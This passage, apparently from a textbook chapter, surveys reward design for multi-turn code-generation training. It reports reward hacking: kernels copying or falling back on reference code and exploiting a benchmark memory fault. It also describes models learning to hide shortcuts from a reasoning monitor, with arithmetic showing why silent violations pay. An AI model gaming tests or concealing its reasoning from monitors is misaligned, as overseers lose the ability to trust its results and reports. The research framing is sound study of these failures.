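- In backend programming, the model starts with a vague description of a Python function of up to 50 lines. A second language model plays the person. It reads the reference code and answers questions in words but writes no code. The final reward is 1 if the function passes all 10 hidden tests and 0 otherwise.
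- In frontend design, the model writes a web page of about 100 lines. The simulated person compares the rendered page with a reference page and describes the differences. The final reward is the similarity of the two pages according to CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers for comparison.

Most turns in the programming task are questions, so no test can score them directly. A question about empty lists is useful if the reference code treats them specially, and otherwise wastes a turn. A critic with access to the reference code can tell useful questions from wasted ones long before the final tests.

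SWEET-RL trains on stored runs, 15,000 for programming and 6,000 for web pages, in three steps.

1. It pairs runs on the same task and marks the one with the higher final reward as preferred.
2. It trains the critic to give the preferred run a higher total advantage. The loss for each pair is

$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\sum_t A(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta\sum_t A(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big)$$

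3. At each turn the policy proposes 16 responses and the critic ranks them. Training then makes responses from the top half more likely than responses from the bottom half, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs.

Here $A$ is the critic's estimate of a turn's advantage, the signs $+$ and $-$ mark the preferred and rejected runs, and $\beta$ sets the scale. For programming, the critic is a language model. Its estimate is the log of the ratio between the probability it gives the response and the probability its untrained copy gives, divided by the number of tokens in the response. Without this division, the policy wrote increasingly short responses and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

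Zhou and colleagues compared SWEET-RL with multi-turn DPO, which uses no critic and learns from pairs of whole runs. A page counts as a win if it is closer to the reference than the one OpenAI's GPT-4o produced.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Programming success | Web-page win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference | 31.2% | – |

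SWEET-RL beat multi-turn DPO by 6.0 points on programming and 5.4 on web pages. Without the reference it did worse than multi-turn DPO, so on programming its whole advantage came from the hidden information. But access to the reference alone was not enough. When Zhou and colleagues gave it to an untrained judge model that picked the best response at each turn, the improvement was limited, because the judge often responded to length and format instead of usefulness. The trained critic also needed plenty of data, and with 3,000 stored runs SWEET-RL trailed multi-turn DPO.

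Privileged information doesn't let the policy learn what it has no way to find out. On average, training follows

$$\bar r(o,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,r(o,a,c) \mid o\,]$$

which is the reward averaged over all the hidden information consistent with what the policy has read. Suppose half the hidden references for the same brief show a striped tower and half a white one. If a striped drawing scores 0.80 against the first and 0.40 against the second, it is worth 0.60 to the policy. Asking the user about stripes could do better, but only in a loop that allows questions. In a loop without them, a strict comparison with the reference mostly adds noise.

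### What learned evaluators read

Whoever trains an evaluator must decide how much of the run to include in its input. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward over states and actions, where the state contains the task and the entire interaction so far. The evaluator's input includes the model's thoughts, its actions and the environment's responses, except the response to the latest action, so it has to score each step without access to the result.

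To get training scores, Xia and colleagues built a search tree of possible runs for each task and gave each state the average final reward of the runs that passed through it. They then trained a language model to predict these scores. At test time, this evaluator picked the best of five complete attempts, and the policy's weights stayed fixed.

Xia and colleagues also changed the evaluator's input to find out which parts mattered. Across nine tasks, including web shopping, text games and tool use, the standard input gave an average score of 61.5, compared with 52.7 without the evaluator. Adding the latest response raised the average only to 62.0. Removing all responses gave 61.2, removing the thoughts gave 61.1, and removing both gave 58.3. They conclude that the evaluator relies mainly on the actions.

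This is some evidence that an evaluator can do nearly as well without written reasoning. The finding about results probably transfers less well to code, because an evaluator can guess what happens when a player opens a drawer in a text game, but a single wrong character can break a program in ways that are hard to predict by reading. Even in the games, the averages hide large differences. For example, the score in a maze task fell from 80 to 44 without thoughts and responses.

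In *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator sees the results of actions. In the computer-use experiments, a policy clicks and types on a desktop. The evaluator, also a language model, receives a summary of the earlier actions, the two most recent screenshots and the action taken between them. The screenshots show what changed, and the summary gives the context in a much shorter form than the full record. In a text game, the evaluator receives a summary of earlier actions and their consequences.

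The evaluator reasons about the step's quality and its likely effect on the final outcome, then answers 1 or −1. The system asks it three times and combines the answers with the result of the run:

$$R_i = O + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{i,j}$$

The outcome $O$ is 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one, $S_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th judgement of step $i$, $m$ is 3 and $\lambda$ is normally 1. If two of the three judgements of a step are favourable, its reward is 1.33 in a successful run and −0.67 in a failed one. The same action with the same immediate result can therefore receive very different rewards depending on what happens later in the run.

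With the evaluator kept fixed, this reward raised success on computer-use tasks of the kinds in the training set from 40.4% to 48.3%. Training the evaluator as well raised it to 49.6%, and adjusting task difficulty brought it to 52.1%. Before any training, the evaluator's judgements of single steps agreed with a stronger model's 86.0% of the time, but its judgements predicted the final outcome only 55.2% of the time. The input may be part of the reason, since two screenshots can show that a click worked without showing that it was a good idea.

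For programming tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced this judge with a model that writes unit tests. Each test checks one aspect of the program, and the policy's reward is the share of tests that pass. The evaluator therefore affects the reward only through the results of running these tests.

### Which part of the output counts as the action

A model's response often mixes a plan with a program, so the designer must decide which words count as the action. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) settle this with a strict format for agents that work through a command line. Each response has a name, a plan and either code to run or a final answer. The system enforces the format while the model writes, and a parser records where each part begins and ends.

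Only the code or the final answer counts as the action. The system neither runs nor scores the plan, and the training update skips the plan's tokens, so the plan's text gets no direct reward. The plan can still change during training because the same weights produce both the plan and the action.

Su and Wen also use the structure of the code to assign credit. They parse each shell command into a syntax tree, turn the tree into a sequence of symbols $\sigma(a)$, and measure the distance between two commands as

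$$d(a_i,a_j) = \frac{\operatorname{Lev}(\sigma(a_i),\sigma(a_j))}{\max(|\sigma(a_i)|,|\sigma(a_j)|)}$$

where $\operatorname{Lev}$ counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Two searches for different words in different folders come out as nearly the same action. The method, called A³, combines three comparisons: the run's return against other attempts at the task, against attempts that used similar commands at the same turn, and between branches that followed similar histories.

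On tasks that required both a printed answer and edited files, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with A³ got 21.9% exactly right, against 11.3% for the best competing method. When A³ used only the comparison of whole runs, the model scored 10.9%. These tests support comparing commands by structure, but they don't isolate the effect of leaving out the plan. Su and Wen acknowledge that similar commands can have different effects, depending on the paths and files involved. For example, a command that deletes a temporary folder has the same structure as one that deletes the user's work.

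### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which the reward did depend on the model's written reasoning, because a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to it. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

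Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% decline was in the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the evaluator no longer had access to the reasoning, the frequency of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This was one small run outside any production model, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

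OpenAI had earlier deliberately tried a reward that depended on the agent's reasoning. According to *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, a second model could detect reward hacking in coding tasks far better by reading the agent's reasoning than by reading only its actions and outputs. Adding that monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when training pressure was low, but under stronger pressure the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking.

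In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) writes that a violation raises the expected reward if its gain $g$ exceeds the penalty $k$ multiplied by the probability $p$ of detection. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.30 to the reward and the penalty is 0.50. If the monitor catches 80% of the shortcuts that the model mentions, taking one and mentioning it lowers the reward by 0.10 on average. If the monitor catches 20% of unmentioned shortcuts, taking one without mentioning it raises the reward by 0.20 on average. Training then favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it over either mentioning it or not taking it.

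Leaving the reasoning out of the reward removes the direct pressure on it, but Baum argues that this doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. If reasoning that justifies a violation leads to a rewarded action, training can strengthen that reasoning even if the evaluator never reads it. The argument for excluding reasoning is that it then remains more useful as evidence for a monitor whose judgments don't affect the reward.

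The model can adapt its own text to the evaluator, so who writes an input matters as much as what it contains. The table covers a loop like the lighthouse's and the systems above.

| Possible input | Who writes it | Does the policy see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | designer, or a user | yes |
| Program text | model | yes |
| Written reasoning or plan | model | yes, while writing; later only if the loop keeps it |
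| Output, errors or rendered picture | environment, by running the model's program | usually |
| Files or screenshots before and after a step | environment, though the model's actions change them | usually, at least in part |
| Scores and turn count in the summary | designer's code | yes |
| Free-text notes in the summary | model | yes |
| Full history | model and environment | only through the summary, unless the loop keeps it |
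| Summary of past actions made for the evaluator | designer's code or a separate model | not necessarily |
| Reference solution or picture | designer | no |
| Hidden tests | designer, or a separate model | no |
| Instructions to a judge model | designer | usually not |

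## When the reward is computed and how earlier turns get credit

An evaluator can only use information that exists when it computes the reward. Before the program runs, it has only the program's text. After the loop ends, it also has the results of every later turn, so the designer can credit an early program for a success several turns later.

### Five moments for computing a reward

| Moment | What the evaluator can use | Main cost |
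|---|---|---|
| Before the program runs | the finished text | very little |
| While the model is writing | the unfinished text | many calls to a scorer, usually a trained model |
| Just after the program runs | output, errors, test results, running time | one execution per turn |
| At the end of the run | the final program and its results on hidden tests | one full evaluation per run |
| Afterwards, with hindsight | the results of all later turns | a wait until the run ends, and sometimes extra attempts |

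Before the program runs, a check can catch a forbidden command or a missing code block, and a person or a model can approve a plan. Nobody knows whether the program works until it runs, and how long that takes depends on the language. *LEAP* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, notes that earlier multi-turn methods mostly used languages like Python, where programs are very quick to check. When code is harder to verify, running the code from every turn of every attempt slows training drastically.

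The evaluator can compute a score before the loop uses it. For example, a picture's score is available as soon as the renderer finishes, but the loop can wait until the run is over to add it to the rewards of earlier turns.

### A reward at the end of the run

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, gave an early example of an end-of-run reward for code. Their model had three attempts at a programming-contest problem. After each attempt, the loop ran a small set of public tests and returned any failures. The run ended when the program passed all the public tests or the attempts ran out, and a larger set of private tests then helped decide the reward:

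$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run ends and all tests pass} \\ -1 & \text{if the run ends and any test fails} \\ -0.2 & \text{if the program is not valid code} \end{cases}$$

Training used no discounting, and a separate penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Keeping some tests private stopped the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from error messages. It also saved time, because the full set of tests ran only once.

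Gehring and colleagues added the −0.2 penalty after early experiments in which the model wrote invalid code before the last turn. An end-of-run reward doesn't directly discourage this, since a broken draft doesn't lower the reward if the last program passes.

They trained with PPO, which uses a second network to predict the final reward before each turn, so the credit can differ somewhat between turns. If the network predicts 0.2 before the first turn and 0.6 before the second, and the second program passes and earns a reward of 1, the advantages (reward minus prediction) are 0.8 and 0.4, leaving out the penalty for drift.

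On CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, training raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 27.5% to 40.1% and that of the 8B version from 10.5% to 16.0%. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with errors from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired their programs much less reliably, which shows that they had learned to use the feedback.

A reward computed at the end of a run still provides only one number for training every turn. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) lists several methods that derive a signal for each step from the outcome.

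### How Kevin learns from later turns

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) spreads credit over the turns without a second network. Its model writes GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor. Each task supplies a reference program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and the model must write a version in CUDA, a lower-level language, that gives the same results faster. Training started from QwQ-32B and used 180 tasks, all from the benchmark KernelBench. The test set had 100 other tasks, 80 of them newly written.

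Each turn has three steps.

1. The model reads the task, its earlier kernels, their test results and a short summary of the changes it made each time. The full reasoning would reach 50,000 to 100,000 tokens within a few turns, so the loop discards it.
2. The model reasons again from the start, writes a complete new kernel and summarizes its changes.
3. The evaluator checks the text for forbidden code, compiles the kernel, runs it on random inputs and compares its output with the reference. If the kernel is correct, the evaluator also measures its running time.

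The score of a kernel is

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \dfrac{T_{\text{PyTorch}}}{T_{\text{new}}} & \text{if its output is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

where $T_{\text{PyTorch}}$ is the running time of the reference and $T_{\text{new}}$ that of the new kernel. A correct kernel scores 1.3 if it matches the reference's speed and 2.3 if it is twice as fast.

Baronio and colleagues found the weight of 0.3 by experiment. With a weight of 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored speed less. With a weight of 0, the reward also stopped rising. When they rewarded kernels that merely compiled or ran, the model produced kernels that compiled but weren't correct. A length penalty, tested on a smaller model, was worse still because after ten training steps the model no longer wrote out any reasoning.

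The model was first trained on single attempts, and its reward levelled off after about 50 steps. Many kernels were one small fix away from working but scored 0, and the model avoided risky optimizations. So training switched to runs of four turns, with 16 runs per task. Each turn became a separate training example, and GRPO compared all 64 examples for a task with each other.

They considered these rules for how much credit each turn should get, where $r_i$ is the score of turn $i$ and $T$ is the last turn.

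- The greedy rule gives each turn its own score.
- The best-of-run rule gives every turn the best score in the run.
- The sum rule adds up the current and later scores, with later ones discounted: $R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$.
- The maximum rule takes the largest discounted score from the current turn onward: $R_t = \max_{i=t,\dots,T}\gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$.

The greedy rule gave no credit to a slow or broken kernel that led to a fast one. The best-of-run rule gave every turn the same credit, and turns after the best one had to be discarded because they could not have contributed to it. Baronio and colleagues also rejected RLEF's rule of rewarding only the last program, because the model may write a good kernel on the third turn and then break it on the fourth by trying a bolder optimization.

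They tested the sum and maximum rules with discounts of 0.4 and 0.8. The sum with 0.4 started lower but improved most over eight turns, while the maximum with 0.8 did better with fewer turns. They report no scores for the greedy and best-of-run rules, so the case against those two rests mostly on reasoning rather than test results.

### The lighthouse under each rule

The lighthouse pictures scored 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.70. The sum rule is easiest to work out backwards from the last turn. With a discount of 0.4, the fourth turn gets 0.70, the third gets 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.68, the second gets 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.772, and the first gets 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.772 = 0.509.

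| Rule | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Final score | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Best of run | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Maximum, discount 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Maximum, discount 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Sum, discount 0.4 | 0.509 | 0.772 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Sum, discount 0.8 | 1.214 | 1.268 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

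With a discount of 0.4, the maximum rule gives the same credit as the greedy rule unless the next picture scores more than 2.5 times as much as the current one. The two rules differ more often with GPU kernels, where a failed program scores 0 and any later success gives it some credit under the maximum rule.

The rules differ most on the third turn, which made the picture worse. If this run were the whole comparison group, the greedy rule would give the third turn 0.05 less than the average turn, and training would discourage it. The sum rule with 0.4 would give it slightly more than the average (0.68 against 0.665), so training would mildly reinforce it. The third picture may have helped the model find the fourth, or the model may have recovered in spite of it. We can't tell which from a single run, and the sum rule credits the third turn either way.

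The sum rule also gives the last turn less credit because no turns follow it. If all four pictures scored 0.50, the credits would be 0.81, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.50. Kevin's baseline is an average over all turns, so its final programs start below average even when they are no worse than earlier ones. In principle the effect cancels out, since good and bad final programs lose the same amount, but it makes training noisier. A separate baseline for each turn would avoid this problem. Baronio and colleagues found that when training went on too long, nonsense text appeared first in the final turn and then spread to earlier ones, though they don't connect this with the baseline.

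### Kevin's results and the copied reference code

In the main test, each model had 16 runs of eight turns on each task. A task with no correct kernel counted as a speedup of zero.

| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Mean speedup, best of 16 runs | Mean speedup, average run | Tasks with a kernel at least 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53x | 0.08x | 10% |
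| Trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85x | 0.35x | 16% |
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10x | 0.40x | 20% |

Training over several turns made no difference to correctness. The two trained models also each matched or beat PyTorch on 43% of tasks. Kevin's speedups were larger on average, but with 100 tasks, a few large speedups can raise the mean considerably.

The comparison also doesn't show that the sum rule caused the advantage. Unlike the single-attempt model, Kevin had practised revising kernels, so the two models differed in more than how they received credit. Comparing Kevin with a model trained over four turns with the greedy rule would isolate the effect of the sum rule.

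In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Baronio and colleagues found that the model sometimes got high scores by copying the PyTorch reference or falling back on it. A direct copy scores 1.3 because it is correct and runs as fast as the reference. The model also wrapped a broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch, or defined a class that inherited everything from the reference and added nothing. When a model can rarely write a correct kernel, a copied one may be the only success in its group, and GRPO then reinforces it strongly.

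They switched to a stronger starting model, which could earn rewards without cheating, and gave a score of 0 to any program that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations or the Python keywords `try`, `except` or `pass`. The checks were still necessary because the stronger model had been rewriting the simple operations and leaving the compute-heavy ones in PyTorch.

They also fixed a fault in KernelBench by running the new kernel before the reference. The test had run the reference first, so the new kernel could reuse the memory that held the correct answer and pass while computing only part of the output.

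### The argument that one step is enough

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that spreading credit over earlier turns is unnecessary when tests decide whether a program is correct. Whether a program passes depends only on the problem and the program, so the model could write a correct program on the next turn whatever it wrote before.

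The formal version uses the best possible policy. Let $V^*(s)$ be its return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from writing program $a$ first and following the best policy afterwards. The difference, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, is the advantage of $a$, and it is never positive because no program beats the best choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, a task is one-step recoverable if

$$-1 \le A^*(s,a) \le 0 \quad \text{for every state and program}$$

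so that a bad program costs at most one turn's reward. This is the version in *COBALT*, a later method by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026). Jain and colleagues wrote only $A^* \le 1$, which every task satisfies, but their proof needs the lower bound.

To derive the property, let $R(x,a)$ be the score of program $a$ on problem $x$, and suppose that the best return from the next turn onward, $V^*_{t+1}$, is the same whatever the model writes now. Then

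$$Q^*(s_t,a) = R(x,a) + \gamma V^*_{t+1}, \qquad V^*(s_t) = \max_{a'} R(x,a') + \gamma V^*_{t+1}$$

$$A^*(s_t,a) = R(x,a) - \max_{a'} R(x,a')$$

The future terms cancel (Jain and colleagues omit them from the start), so the greedy rule, which picks the best program for this turn, also picks the best one for the whole run.

Jain and colleagues also prove that the shortfall of a policy trained to imitate an expert grows in proportion to the number of turns $T$. They write the shortfall as a sum of the expert's advantages, one for each turn, and recoverability limits each advantage to 1. Without recoverability, one mistake can spoil all the later turns, and the shortfall can grow with $T^2$.

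µCODE trains a model in a loop. The model attempts each problem over several turns, and a second model, the verifier, learns to rank correct programs above incorrect ones. For each problem, µCODE picks the program the verifier ranks highest and trains the model to write it from every state the model reached, including those after failed attempts.

The table gives success rates after up to three attempts on two sets of short Python problems. Multi-STaR, the comparison method, trains on complete runs that ended in a correct program.

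| Model and test set | Before training | Multi-STaR | µCODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, MBPP | 38.9% | 36.7% | 37.9% |
| Llama 1B, HumanEval | 29.3% | 33.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama 8B, MBPP | 58.9% | 57.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 8B, HumanEval | 60.4% | 59.8% | 57.9% |

µCODE came first in two cases out of four. With the verifier choosing among five programs at every turn, it led by about two points at 1B and roughly tied with the other methods at 8B. The training set had only 374 problems, so these results are weak support for the general claim.

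COBALT tests the idea at a larger scale, on 5,853 contest problems, and needs no verifier.

1. A reference model attempts each problem 16 times, with up to three turns per run.
2. The method keeps runs that contain at least one correct program and drops problems that are too easy.
3. It cuts each run into partial runs, one ending before each turn.
4. The model in training reads a partial run and writes only the next program. GRPO compares 16 such programs, using rewards based mainly on the share of tests passed.

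The slow part, generating whole runs turn by turn, happens only once. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, COBALT raised the success rate of R1-Distill 8B from 22.7% to 31.7% and that of Qwen3 8B from 32.3% to 38.5%. These rates are from the end of a loop with more turns than the models had trained on, and their programs kept improving over the extra turns.

After three revisions, Qwen3 8B trained with COBALT solved 34.9% of problems. Published results for the same starting model trained on full multi-turn runs were 30.5% and 33.1%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a controlled comparison, because the training data and settings differed.

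They also prove that training on stored partial runs lowers the average score per turn by at most $2\sqrt{2}\,(T+1)\sqrt{\eta}$. Here $\eta$ limits how far the trained model may drift from the reference model in any state, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. The proof doesn't use one-step recoverability and would hold for any task with scores between 0 and 1. With three turns and $\eta = 0.0005$, the highest drift measured in their experiments, the bound is 0.25. That figure is probably too low, because they measured average drift and the theorem requires a limit that holds in every state.

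### Where a single step falls short

One-step recoverability describes the best possible policy, which could write a perfect program on the first turn and wouldn't need a loop. If the only reward is a number between 0 and 1 at the end of the run, both $Q^*$ and $V^*$ lie in that range, so any task satisfies the numerical bound, even one in which the first mistake can't be corrected. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the program written on one turn doesn't change what the model can achieve on later turns.

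This often fails for a real model, even when it holds for the best policy. Kevin's task fits the derivation, since a kernel's score depends only on the kernel, but the improvements build on each other. In one test run, the first kernel achieved 1.06x and the second didn't compile. The third reordered the loops to read memory more efficiently but slowed down to 0.61x. The fourth used a better loop order and reached 1.19x. The next two changes had no measurable effect, and the seventh kernel reached 1.93x after the model fixed a size in advance so that the compiler could unroll the loops. The greedy rule would give the broken second kernel 0, while Kevin's sum rule would give it about 0.76.

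With a fixed budget of 128 kernels per task, Kevin's best kernels averaged 1.10x when it made 16 runs of eight turns and 0.65x when it made 128 separate attempts. The model before training also did better with eight turns, at 0.53x against 0.42x. On contest problems, however, Gehring and colleagues found that models they had not trained seldom gained from seeing their failed programs. GPT-4o solved 25.3% of the CodeContests problems with three independent attempts and 24.3% with three successive ones. So the case for crediting earlier turns is stronger when a score can keep rising than when a program either passes or fails.

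Chen and colleagues kept only runs containing a correct program because a real policy falls short of the best one. They also grouped 250 problems by how often the reference model's runs contained a correct program and compared success rates before and after COBALT.

| Runs with a correct program | Qwen3 8B before COBALT | After COBALT |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 25–50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
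| 50–75% | 52.2% | 68.5% |
| Over 75% | 87.4% | 92.6% |

The gain was largest in the second group, where the model could recover, but not yet reliably. On the hardest problems, it still failed more than nine times out of ten.

The history can also mislead a model. *TurnFlow* (2026) studies conversations in which users add facts and constraints over several turns. Models could solve many of the cases they had consistently failed when the same information was put into one prompt. Earlier commitments in the conversation had made the correct answer harder to reach.

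Chen and colleagues created a similar problem in code by swapping the expected outputs of two public tests. Models often abandoned correct programs to satisfy a wrong test. The success rate of a Qwen3 8B model trained with COBALT fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight revisions, and the training had raised the number of edits that followed a wrong test from 229 to 855. Because the partial runs were already stored, Chen and colleagues could insert false test results into them and train again. The number of such edits then fell to 85, and the success rate rose over the eight revisions to 50.5%. The retrained model did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, apparently because it had become more reluctant to act on feedback.

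In some environments, even the best policy can't recover from certain mistakes. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a Python-writing agent on AppWorld, which simulates applications including a payment service. If the agent pays the wrong person, the payment stays in the database, and the tests check for unwanted changes. A correct next program may not be enough, because here $V^*_{t+1}$ depends on what the agent has already done.

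The agent's only reward was the share of tests passed at the end of a run of up to 40 interactions. It still beat OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points, and during training it became about three times less likely to give up after a failed call. An end-of-run reward can therefore work over many turns, at least when there are six runs of each task to compare.

### MURPHY and credit from several continuations

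Kevin scores an early program by the one continuation that followed it, while *MURPHY* (2025) uses several. The model writes a group of programs for a problem, and for each one that fails some tests, it writes a new group of revisions, given that program's error messages. Once the resulting tree is complete, the method passes scores back from the revisions to the program they started from.

Let $r(v)$ be the score of program $v$, $\mathcal{C}(v)$ the set of its revisions and $\tilde r$ the adjusted score. The method has two versions, which both leave the score unchanged if a program has no revisions:

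$$\text{MARS:}\quad \tilde r(v) = \max\Big(r(v),\ \max_{u\in\mathcal{C}(v)}\tilde r(u)\Big)$$

$$\text{MERS:}\quad \tilde r(v) = \frac{r(v) + \gamma\,\operatorname{mean}_{u\in\mathcal{C}(v)}\tilde r(u)}{2}$$

The 2 in MERS applies to trees with two turns.

Suppose one lighthouse draft scores 0.20 and its four revisions score 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Another draft scores 0.35 and its revisions score 0.40, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. MARS gives the drafts 0.60 and 0.40, which ranks the first higher, while MERS with $\gamma = 1$ gives them 0.30 and 0.35, which ranks the second higher. MARS suits a loop that keeps its best result, but one lucky revision can give a poor draft a high score.

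GRPO then compares each program only with others written from the same prompt. This avoids the problem with Kevin's baseline, which compares first turns with last turns.

On models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, MARS matched or beat MERS. The largest difference was on HumanEval with OLMo-2 7B, where MARS scored 52.2% and MERS 41.9%. With up to three attempts, MURPHY also beat µCODE and a version of GRPO that gives every turn the run's final reward, by up to 6.2 points over the better of the two. This is the most direct evidence that credit from later turns helps with ordinary test-based problems, although all the models were small and were trained on only 1,000 problems.

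The drawback of this method is the number of programs it requires. Eight first attempts can lead to 64 revisions, so each problem may need 72 programs, and a third turn could add 512 more. One remedy is to train only on the groups of revisions whose scores vary most. Keeping 40 of the 72 programs cut the time per training step by 21% and lowered success by less than a point. The saving is modest because the model still has to write all 72 programs and the evaluator still has to run them.

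### What happens to the first attempt

Crediting earlier turns for later results can weaken a model's first attempts, since a poor start reduces the reward little if the model can repair it. When both models made 128 separate attempts, the single-attempt model did slightly better than Kevin, at 0.70x against 0.65x. RLEF raised the 8B model's success rate with feedback but lowered its success rate on independent attempts from 11.8% to 9.7%. The 70B model improved at both.

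*MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), another system for GPU kernels, therefore anchors the reward for the whole run on the first turn. This is meant to let the model learn from corrections without making its first attempt worse or encouraging it to exploit the extra turns.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026) reaches the opposite result for a model that writes code to reproduce charts. Training used two turns, and the experiments included rewards for the first version and a bonus for improving on it, but rewarding only the second version worked best. This may differ from Kevin's result because there is little credit to divide between only two turns. The right choice also depends on which program the user receives. A rough first version is acceptable in a chart tool that always makes a second pass, but not in a coding assistant whose users often accept the first answer.

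## Scoring a program by running it

Between a program's text and its reward lie several stages of checking, each of which catches some faults and misses others. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the model writes this:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

The function works for the list 3, 1, 2. For 5, 5, 3 it returns 5, although the right answer is 3.

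### The stages of an evaluator

| Stage | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | invalid syntax, such as a missing bracket | misspelt names, wrong results |
| Compiling or building | missing libraries and, in some languages, mismatched types | errors that depend on the input |
| Running in isolation | crashes, endless loops, excessive memory use | wrong output |
| Tests | wrong output on the inputs tried | wrong output on other inputs |
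| Measuring speed or size | slow or long programs | whether the program is correct |

The faulty function passes the first three stages and fails only when a test includes a repeated number. In the lighthouse loop, an XML parser and a renderer serve as these early stages, and file size is easy to measure, but the loop has no test after them.

A basic evaluator needs only a few lines of code. The sandbox is an isolated environment with no network access and limits on time and memory.

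```python
def evaluate(program, tests):
    try:
        ast.parse(program)
    except SyntaxError:
        return 0.0
    sandbox = start_sandbox()
    if not sandbox.ready:
        raise SetupFailure      # discard the attempt, don't score it
    passed = [sandbox.run(program, t.input, timeout=3) == t.expected
              for t in tests]
    return sum(passed) / len(passed)
```

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a simpler reward function that runs the program and its tests in a temporary folder. It returns 1 if every test passes, and 0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds. A temporary folder doesn't stop a program from reading other files or using the network, so the textbook warns that a real system needs a proper sandbox.

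For repairs to existing software, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how to build the evaluator from a past change to the project. The pipeline separates the developers' fix from the tests they added, restores the code to its state before the fix, and runs those tests on the model's version.

Training can shift a program's failures to a later stage. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write robot programs. The reward was a weighted sum of signals from a syntax checker, a style checker and a simulator. Before training, 77 of the model's 80 test programs stopped with Python errors and the other three attempted something physically impossible. After training, 11 had Python errors, 28 attempted something impossible, 27 ran without completing the task and 14 succeeded.

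### When the evaluator is at fault

A low score can also come from a fault in the evaluator. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains agents to repair software, lists faults such as incomplete builds and grading scripts that needed a network connection. In 2.5% of cases the grader applied the reference fix, so the result did not depend on the model's work. The paper recommends reporting a failed setup explicitly instead of giving a reward of zero, which would penalize an untested program.

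A program that times out may contain an endless loop, use a slow method, or have run on a busy machine. A longer time limit reduces false failures, but every endless loop then uses more computing time.

A flaky test gives different results for the same program, for example because the test depends on the clock. If a suite has 20 such tests and a correct program passes each one 99% of the time, the program passes the whole suite only 82% of the time. GRPO can magnify the error. If all eight attempts in a group are correct and one fails by chance, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Designers can find many flaky tests in advance by running the reference solution several times.

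### Tests that accept wrong programs

Random errors in the reward partly average out over training, but a weak test produces the same error every time. If no test of `second_largest` contains a repeated number, a version that fails only on repeated numbers earns full marks in every attempt.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks in two collections of software problems had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. To see how such tests affect training, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks in two ways that differed only in the tests. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task.

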